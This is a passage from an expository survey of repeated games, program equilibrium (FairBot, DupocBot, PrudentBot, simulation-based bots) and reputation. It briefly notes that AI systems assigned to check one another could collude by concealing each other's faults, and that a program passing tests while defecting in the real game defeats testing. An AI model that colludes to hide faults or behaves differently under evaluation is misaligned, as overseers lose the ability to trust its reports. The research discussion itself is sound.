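If the signals are correlated, a player can learn something about how its own review is going. A firm with poor sales may infer that demand is weak everywhere, that its rival's sales are poor too, and that the rival will blame it for cheating. It then has less reason to keep cooperating. Matsushima's 2002 paper solves this by having each firm count an event that depends on the rival's price but not on the state of demand. Such an event almost always exists if the firms' signals can take enough different values. The firms can then sustain a cartel without communicating, even though each could cut its price in secret.

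*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) extends the folk theorem to nearly all two-player games with private signals. The players don't need to communicate, but they must be very patient and their signals must take enough different values. Like the other folk theorems, it guarantees an agent nothing against an opponent whose strategy doesn't match the agent's.

### What talking adds

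Players can reconcile their records by talking. If Bob says he saw Ann defect and Ann says she cooperated, both know that their records differ and can agree to continue cooperating. But Ann could say the same after defecting on purpose. Bob can safely accept such explanations only about as often as he expects errors to occur, so he still has to count how often Ann gives them.

Players may also lie about what the other player did. Bob might invent a defection if he expected compensation, or hide a real one if punishing Ann would also hurt him. One remedy is to let his report affect Ann's future payoff but not his own, so he gains nothing by lying. Sugaya's 2012 paper uses a harsher remedy when two players send messages that would be very unlikely if both were honest. Both return to the single-game equilibrium for a long time, because nobody can tell which of them lied.

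Several folk theorems for private signals rely on communication of this kind. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies one to firms that agree to share security information, where each firm can judge only privately whether the others do. In larger groups, it also matters who can talk to whom. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' moves and talk only to their neighbours. The folk theorem holds in this setting if and only if the network stays connected after any one player is removed. Otherwise, some player is the only link between two parts of the group and controls all the news that passes between them.

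### Why worse observation requires more patience

When signals are less accurate, players need more rounds to detect cheating, so the punishment comes later and they must care more about the future. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √(N × detectability × payoff variance),

where N = δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds still to come. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies during the game. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a signal that shows the wrong move with probability e, it equals (1 − 2e)²/(e(1 − e)).

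The table shows how many future rounds give the same limit at different error rates, assuming ten rounds are just enough at 5% and payoff variance stays the same.

| Error rate | Detectability | Expected future rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 76 |
| 40% | 0.17 | About 1,000 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. At δ = 0.9 and a 5% error rate, deterring this requires a payoff variance of at least 0.026, which the players could produce by defecting together in fewer than 1% of rounds. At a 40% error rate, the variance must be at least 2.67. Nearly steady cooperation can't be an equilibrium at that error rate, because the players would earn 3 in almost every round and their payoffs would vary too little.

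The limit applies to public and private signals, and it would still apply if a neutral mediator collected everyone's observations. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse for public signals. If the players are patient enough relative to how well they can detect deviations, they can reach any payoffs that are better for everyone than a single-game equilibrium.

Large groups can have the same difficulty, because a total, such as a fishing fleet's catch, shows very little about what any one member did. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proves that when signals barely depend on any one player's choice, players in a repeated game must behave in every round almost as they would in an equilibrium of the game played once.

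## Programs that read each other's source code

A single round has no past moves to observe, so a player who knows nothing about the other must risk getting less than its security value to cooperate. Computer programs can avoid this risk because one program can read another's source code before it moves.

Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither author could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already studied this version of the dilemma.

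### Cooperating only with exact copies

All three proposed the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch.

CliqueBot is unexploitable in all three senses and avoids even the small losses that tit-for-tat can incur. It cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate, so it always gets at least 1 and at least as much as its opponent, and the opponent never gets more than 3.

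CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only if both authors write exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, although comments don't affect what a program does. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the examples of an extra space and an author who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Ann and Bob can agree on a text beforehand, but if they write their programs independently, the texts will almost never match.

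Looser comparisons of text are easier to satisfy but also easier to fake. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating only after finding a proof

Ann cares about what Bob's program will do, not how he wrote it. Her program could run his to find out. But if his program also runs hers, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

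Barasz and colleagues' FairBot instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can also describe programs, because numbers can encode a program's text and every step it takes.

FairBot searches proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch therefore limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. The bounded version is called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

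DupocBot is never exploited, because it cooperates only if it has found a proof that the other program will cooperate. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates alone, whatever k is and whatever program it faces, so it has the same three guarantees as CliqueBot.

DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. For a program that always cooperates, a fairly short proof exists, so DupocBot cooperates if k is large enough. If k is only 10, no proof of cooperation is short enough, and DupocBot defects against everyone.

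### Why two copies don't wait for each other forever

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This is surprising because it seems that neither proof can start without the other, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% predicted defection.

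The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication just from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

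The proof of Löb's theorem shows how this avoids an endless wait. It relies on a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians know how to construct such a sentence in Peano arithmetic.

1. Suppose that L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, which the proof system can reproduce. So the system can also prove that L has a proof.
2. L states that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
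3. Both programs are searching for such a proof, so they find it and cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so these steps are themselves a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, the supposition in step 1 is true, and both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to cooperate first, and the argument never has to follow what each program expects the other to expect.

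For DupocBot, the whole proof must also fit within k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The proof DupocBot needs has to mention k, but writing k takes only as many characters as it has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than k and fits once k is above some threshold.

The result depends on which move requires a proof. CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. The same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. This happens even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot and never exploits anyone, since it defects only against programs that defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions that cooperate only because they know too little to expect betrayal. They advise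 such institutions to adopt a policy like DupocBot's before revealing how they work.

DupocBot also cooperates with many programs that aren't copies of it. Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. Critch proved a similar result for any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, provided the limits on their searches are large enough and grow with the length of the other program's code. DupocBot defects if the other program's code is too tangled for it to analyze, even if that program would have cooperated.

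### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, getting 3 when it could safely get 5. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, which doesn't respond to how its host treats it and nobody feels obliged to repay. Exploiting unconditional cooperators can also help protect a population, which is the purpose of the friendly rivals' distinguishability test.

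Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program both cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a constant defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot meet both conditions, and the argument from Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation. PrudentBot is as hard to exploit as FairBot, because it too cooperates only after proving that the other program will.

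To tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a constant defector, because both cooperate with PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program can't distinguish the two using only what it can prove about their moves toward it.

This check can't be done in Peano arithmetic alone. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To predict this, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. But if Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, including that the defector will cooperate. PrudentBot would therefore have to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the check in a stronger system that adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an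 axiom.

A similar problem arises when proof searches have a length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a PrudentBot that searches for proofs of up to k characters. Two copies can cooperate only if the proof system can prove, in about k characters, that it contains no contradiction of about that length. Whether it can is an open question. If it can't, the two copies defect, and PrudentBot and DupocBot also defect against each other.

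### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would act against it, and does the same.

Ann and Bob each submit a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other's program and copies its move. Ann's program may simulate Bob's, which may simulate Ann's, and so on, until one cooperates without running another simulation. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so Ann's and Bob's programs always cooperate with each other.

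The chain contains one program with probability ε, two with probability ε(1 − ε), and so on, for an average of 1/ε on each side. At ε = 5%, Ann's computer runs 20 programs on average, including her own. The chance that it runs more than 100 is about 0.6%.

The program's weakness is that it sometimes cooperates with a defector. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and its average payoff is

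1 − ε + 3q − (1 − ε)q².

This is lowest when q is 0, so the worst opponent is a constant defector, against which the program averages 1 − ε. The program therefore falls short of its security value by at most ε, and a similar calculation shows that it averages at most 5ε less than its opponent. The average number of runs is 1 divided by the maximum loss, so halving that loss doubles the running time.

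A blind player who cooperates 5% of the time also gives up 0.05 against a defector, but gains only about 0.15 against a copy of itself. The ε-grounded FairBot gains 2, the full benefit of mutual cooperation.

An opponent also gains nothing by exploiting the program if ε is at most 1/3. The limit is the same as for generous tit-for-tat, because the program in effect forgives a share ε of defections. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, since both begin by cooperating and then copy the opponent.

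These guarantees hold only if the opponent can't detect when it is in a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate in simulations and always get 5 by defecting in the real game. The opponent must also finish running, so a practical version needs a time limit.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, using programs that compare their source code. In equilibrium, such programs can achieve any payoffs that players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked how many of these payoffs are possible when programs simulate each other instead of comparing text.

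The ε-grounded FairBot and its close variants fall well short, because each can respond to only one simulated move. They also fail in larger groups. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. Unless ε is at least 1/2, the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Simulating only one randomly chosen player avoids that problem but may not reveal whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which one player can transfer points between two others, each of whom would gain by defecting. Deterring either one requires punishment from both remaining players. If the first player simulates one of the others and sees a defection, it can't tell whether that player is cheating or punishing the third.

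Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the programs share a sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. In the first round, it moves without simulating any program. In any later round, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round and responds to the full history of moves. Each simulation is of an earlier round than the one that started it, so the process ends.

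Such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others can force it down to, provided the players share random numbers. Without shared random numbers, they can still do this in games where each player's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, as with the two charitable funds. But Cooper and colleagues proved that in some other games, no simulation-based program can reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness.

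### Whether different programs cooperate with each other

Ann might submit FairBot, which looks for proofs, while Bob submits the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two programs would still cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot will. A proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore lead both to cooperate, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

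PrudentBot requires that a program be certain to defect against a constant defector. The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't meet this requirement because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot must be changed slightly to accept defection with probability 1 − ε. The table assumes this change and no limit on the length of proofs.

| Program | Cooperates with a copy | Cooperates with the other programs here, except CliqueBot | Cooperates with unconditional cooperators | Largest shortfall from security value |
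|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Yes | Yes | Yes | ε |

Researchers call the last three programs robust, but Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition. It isn't clear, for example, how severely a program should respond to another that cooperates 95% of the time.

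### Checking the results by computer

Arguments of this type are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect", and stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it instead defects against every program once its search limit is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A proof that the program will defect would therefore also prove that "if" statement, which would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

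Duclaux and colleagues found this while rebuilding the theory in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checked every theorem. The proofs confirm that DupocBot is never exploited and that two copies of it cooperate when k is large enough.

It also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, and the proof system treats the two moves symmetrically. Swapping the moves therefore turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This means DupocBot exploits CupodBot, although CupodBot never exploits any program.

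Duclaux and colleagues then calculated the equilibria when both authors choose from the same eight programs, possibly at random. Some equilibria have full cooperation, some have full defection, and in one both programs cooperate 61% of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each author chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population reached full cooperation, usually with a mixture of DupocBot and more trusting programs. Some of the outcomes behind these figures depend on an assumption about the open question of proof length, and under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see these results partly as a warning, because AI systems assigned to check one another could cooperate by concealing each other's faults.

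### What reading the code doesn't solve

Access to source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. If Bob submits a constant defector, Ann can't get more than 1, so two constant defectors are still a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows lopsided equilibria, such as one that gives Ann 1.5 and Bob 4.

Searching for proofs can be extremely slow. The simplest method tries every possible text in alphabetical order, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 64 possible characters, there are about 10³⁶ texts of just 20 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish almost immediately if each began with the known proof that they cooperate. A prepared proof helps less the more the two programs differ. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas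 a simulation only has to run it.

All of these programs also rely on the code they read being the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues call perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their model. If Bob can show Ann's program a copy of FairBot and then run a constant defector, he gets 5 and she gets 0. Suppose the deception succeeds with probability r, and otherwise Ann's program reads the real code and defects. Bob then averages 1 + 4r, and if r is above 1/2, this is more than the 3 he would get by cooperating. Ann averages 1 − r, which is below her security value of 1 whenever r is above 0.

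## Partial transparency: how much must be known about the other side

DupocBot and similar programs need the other side's complete and genuine code. In most single encounters, a player has only partial evidence, such as a stranger's manner or the results of a few tests. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) argues that such imperfect clues can make honesty beneficial. For example, blushing may embarrass a liar at the time, but being known as someone who blushes when lying is a great advantage when people need to trust each other.

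### Reading strangers with limited accuracy

In a simple model, two players meet once. Each is either a defector or a conditional cooperator, and each forms an impression of the other's type that is correct with probability q. A conditional cooperator cooperates if the other player seems to be one too, and otherwise defects.

When two conditional cooperators meet, each has probability q of recognizing the other and therefore cooperating. If their errors are independent, each gets an average payoff of 1 + 3q − q², the same as two players who know nothing about each other and each cooperate with probability q.

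Against a defector, a conditional cooperator gets 1 if it recognizes the defector, which happens with probability q, and 0 if it doesn't, so its average payoff is q. The defector gets 1 if it is recognized and 5 if it isn't, so its average payoff is 5 − 4q.

| q | Conditional cooperator against its own kind | Conditional cooperator against a defector | Defector against a conditional cooperator | Share of conditional cooperators needed for them to earn more than defectors |
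|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 3 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 2.61 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Any |

At q = 0.5 the impressions are worthless, and a conditional cooperator earns the same as a player who chooses by coin toss. Among conditional cooperators, cooperating conditionally earns more than defecting if 1 + 3q − q² > 5 − 4q, which holds when q is above about 0.63. But a lone conditional cooperator among defectors earns only q, so defectors can keep it out unless q is 1.

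The conditional cooperator falls short of its payoff floor by 1 − q, so only perfect accuracy removes the conflict completely. But even imperfect information lets an agent gain much more from cooperation for the same loss of guaranteed payoff. At q = 0.9, the agent gives up 0.1 and gains 1.89 in self-play, while a blind player who gives up 0.1 gains only 0.29.

An agent can also protect itself from defectors by being more suspicious, though it will then mistake more conditional cooperators for defectors. Its payoff against a defector depends only on how often it recognizes defectors. If it recognizes 99% of defectors but only 60% of conditional cooperators, it averages 0.99 against a defector and still gets 2.44 against another agent like itself.

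People may also cooperate because they think others can see through them. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) studies players who intend to cooperate and believe that, if they switched to defection, the other player would notice with probability α and defect too. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, and the player expects the other to cooperate with probability β. Cooperating is better if αβb > c. In the opening example, each charitable fund that cooperates gives up 10,000 units of value to provide the other with 20,000, so a fund that is sure of the other's cooperation should cooperate if α is above 1/2.

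This condition depends only on what the player believes. A player who overestimates α will cooperate with a defector and get the worst payoff. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Their theory may explain why people cooperate with strangers, but it doesn't protect those people from exploitation.

### Programs that act on beliefs

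Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory of programs that read each other's code to cases where they have only partial information. Ann and Bb each choose a program from a known list. Ann's program receives a belief about Bob's program instead of his code. The belief assigns a probability to each program he might have chosen, and a fixed rule determines which belief each of his choices produces. If every choice produces the same belief, the players are playing the ordinary one-shot game. If the belief always identifies the right program, they have full transparency.

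The new version of DupocBot considers each program that Bob might have chosen and looks for a proof that the program would cooperate. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen caution threshold. Unlike the original, this version is exploitable. If a defecting program leads Ann to assign most of the probability to cooperative programs, Bob can choose that program and exploit her every time. In the model of first impressions, by contrast, errors are random and a defector can't choose to cause them.

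Some information about the other side doesn't help at all. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each replace any program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes whichever move its author wants. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the equilibria in which neither author chooses at random then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The other side might know who wrote a program and in which language, but this wouldn't matter if the author could have written a defector that looked the same.

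Testing can fail for the same reason. If Ann sees only how Bob's program behaves in certain test cases, Bob can write a program that passes every test and defects otherwise. Tests deter him only if his program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much players knew about each other's programs in a game with eight programs. Each player's belief gave more weight to programs that resembled the one the other player had chosen, either in how they act or in how their code is written. Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the program's identity that the belief removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 1/3 is equivalent to learning the answer to one. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

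| Caution | Beliefs based on behavior | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information before they can cooperate, and programs that require certainty need complete information. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Every population at or above these thresholds reached full cooperation, and none below them did. Most populations below the thresholds ended in mutual defection, but those in three narrow ranges of transparency cycled among several programs and cooperated about 20% of the time.

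These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about proof length, which is an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cautious programs could also cooperate at some low levels of transparency, though not at levels in between. Whether more transparency helps in general is also an open question, because new information can change how the programs act. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

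### Cooperating with similar programs

Programs may be able to cooperate with even less information. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies or near-copies of the same software to act for them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive only a single noisy number measuring how much they differ.

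In one example, the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. Ann and Bob each choose a threshold for their program, which cooperates if the difference it receives is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Ann lowers her threshold by x, where x is at most 1/2. The gap between the thresholds also grows by x, so her program defects with probability 2x and Bob's with probability x. Her average payoff rises by 1 point times her own probability of defecting and falls by 3 points times Bob's. Her average is therefore 3 + 2x − 3x, or 3 − x, and she has no reason to lower her threshold. With the usual temptation payoff of 5, however, her average would be 3 + x − 2x², so a small reduction would benefit her. When the temptation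 is stronger, the signal must react more strongly to a change in the program to deter such a reduction.

This arrangement doesn't guarantee Bob his security value. If Ann chooses a threshold of 1/2, her program always defects, but his still cooperates half the time. With a temptation payoff of 4, he averages 0.5, which is below his security value, and she averages 2.5. She would have earned 3 by cooperating, so exploiting Bob leaves her worse off.

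The type of noise matters too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analyze a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 3. Their result implies that if the noise follows a bell curve, these threshold programs cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

If the measure of difference can take any form, a yes-or-no signal can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other program's code. Some of these outcomes give the players unequal payoffs, but they may require a strange measure that counts a program as different from its own copy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that more natural measures, under which copies look most alike, lead to equal payoffs in the best equilibria of many symmetric games. This is because a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other's program.

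They also trained neural networks to play a more complex version of the dilemma. When each network simply learned the best response to the other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but less after training against each other.

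### Paying to simulate the other player

Getting information about another player often takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and could let a company's AI program invest it. If the program cooperates, Alice and the company each earn $25,000. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000, including Alice's savings. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the program first to learn what it will do.

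Without simulation, Alice keeps her money and neither side gains. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which the company defects 7% of the time. Trusting it blindly then costs Alice an expected $7,000, the same as simulating, so she is willing to do either. She simulates five times out of six. The company would get $150,000 by defecting when she doesn't simulate, so defecting would earn it $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. In this equilibrium, Alice averages $16,250 and the company $25,000.

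If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate depends only on the company's payoffs. The company would defect less often, just 1% of the time.

Alice's equilibrium strategy is risky if the company doesn't play its own equilibrium strategy. Against a company that always defects, she would lose an average of $22,500. She could limit her loss to the $7,000 fee by simulating every time. But if the company expected her to do that, it would always cooperate, and she would be tempted to skip the simulation and save the fee.

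Kovařík and colleagues studied games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They proved that, apart from special cases involving ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game, provided that simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

This result requires the simulation to reveal the program's actual move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers simulations that reveal only the probability of each move. In its example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If Bob's program cooperates, each gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her money. Simulating it costs $2,000.

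Bob prefers a program that cooperates 99% of the time to one that always cooperates, because Alice will still trust it. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to about 83%, where she only just breaks even. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend.

Simulation helps again if Alice can secretly choose a safer arrangement that risks only $25,000 but earns each of them only $10,000 if the program cooperates. She prefers this arrangement if the program cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob earns more when she trusts him fully, so he doesn't set the program's cooperation rate below that. In equilibrium, he usually submits this program but sometimes submits one that always defects. With these payoffs, Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,000.

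### When one side sees more

In the investment example, only Alice has to trust the other side, so it is enough that she can see what the company's program will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players take a risk. Suppose Ann and Bob are both conditional cooperators, but Ann reads people correctly 90% of the time and Bob only 60%. Ann averages 1.96 against Bob, but would average 2.6 if she always defected. Bob averages 3.46, but would average only 1.4 if he always defected. Ann's ability to read Bob protects her and gives him a reason to cooperate, but she has little reason to cooperate because he reads her poorly.

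Knowing more about the other player can even hurt. If Ann always reads Bob's program in Chicken and plays the best reply, Bob can exploit her with a program that never yields, just as he could exploit an agent that learns to yield. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games the option to simulate the other player leaves a player worse off, even when simulation is free and voluntary.

Simulation can also harm both players if cooperation depends on privacy. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them protects the money with a secret password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, it can steal the money, so the first partner refuses to join. The password would stay secret if the simulation showed only that it was random. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues proves that this more limited simulation improves outcomes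 in some such games.

### Faked signals

A blush is useful evidence because few people can control it, but many other signals are easier to fake. Suppose conditional cooperators recognize both types 90% of the time, but a defector can use a disguise that lowers its own chance of detection to 50%. Against a conditional cooperator, a defector averages 1.4 without the disguise. With it, the defector averages 3, minus whatever payoff it gives up to use the disguise, and the conditional cooperator averages only 0.5. Conditional cooperators average 2.89 with each other, so a disguised defector does better than they do if it gives up less than 0.11.

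People can respond to impostors by checking more carefully, but checking is worth the effort only if there are enough of them to catch. In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, Fearon (2013) observes that the amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it depend on each other.

Suppose defectors look exactly like cooperators, but a player can give up 0.05 points for a check that always exposes them. A check saves 1 point against a defector and nothing against a cooperator, so it is worthwhile only if more than 5% of players are defectors. When defectors are rarer than that, cooperators stop checking and defection does better than cooperation; when they are more common, cooperators check more and defection loses its advantage. At equilibrium, 5% of players are defectors and about half of the cooperators check. As in Alice's simulations, reducing the points given up for a check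 reduces the number of defectors but hardly changes how often people check. Against a defector, a cooperator who always checks loses only 0.05 points, while one who never checks loses its whole security value.

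## Reputation: cooperating safely with strangers

A stranger who hides his intentions still can't change how he has treated other people. If Ann meets Bob only once, she can't punish him later for cheating her. But if others learn what he did, they can refuse to cooperate with him, which gives him a reason to treat her well. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

Most models of reputation use the donation game. In each round, two players meet at random, and one of them (the donor) can give up c points to give the other (the recipient) b points, where b is larger than c. A donor who gives cooperates, and one who refuses defects. The examples here use c = 1 and b = 5. A player who never helps anyone can't lose points, so the security value is 0. A player who helps people who never help in return scores below 0.

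### How often players must know each other's records

Suppose that donors help everyone except known defectors, and that a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who always helps earns b − c. A player who never helps earns (1 − q)b, because it gets help only from donors who don't know its record. Helping is the better choice if

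b − c > (1 − q)b, which means q > c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, donors must know the record more than 20% of the time.

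The same reasoning works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, a defector's average payoff is (1 − q)T + qP. With the usual payoffs this is 5 − 4q, which is less than the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 if q is above 1/2. Grim trigger likewise needs a discount factor δ of 1/2, because q and δ both measure the chance that a defection has consequences in the next encounter.

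A player who cooperates with everyone except known defectors earns 3 among its own kind and q against a defector, which is 1 − q below its security value. At q = 0.9 it falls short by 0.1, the same as a player who judges strangers by first impressions that are 90% accurate. But the player using first impressions earns only 2.89 among its own kind, because it sometimes mistakes a cooperator for a defector. The player using reputation avoids that mistake, because gaps in an otherwise accurate record only make defectors look better than they are.

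### The flaw in image scoring

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players use a rule called image scoring. Helping raises a player's score, refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. The simplest version has only two scores, good for a player that helped the last time it was a donor and bad for one that refused.

Suppose Ann has a good reputation and meets Dan, who never helps anyone. Refusing him saves her 1 point but gives her a bad reputation until her next turn as donor. Players are donors and recipients equally often, so on average she will be a recipient once before then and lose a benefit of 5 points. She therefore does better to help Dan. If everyone reasons this way, everyone helps Dan and nothing deters defection.

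One possible fix is for observers to overlook some refusals. If they overlook a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, or 80% here, Ann loses an expected 1 point by refusing Dan, exactly what she saves by not helping him, so she is willing to refuse. However, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that under this rule every player earns the same, however it behaves, so defectors can spread by chance.

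### Standing and the leading eight

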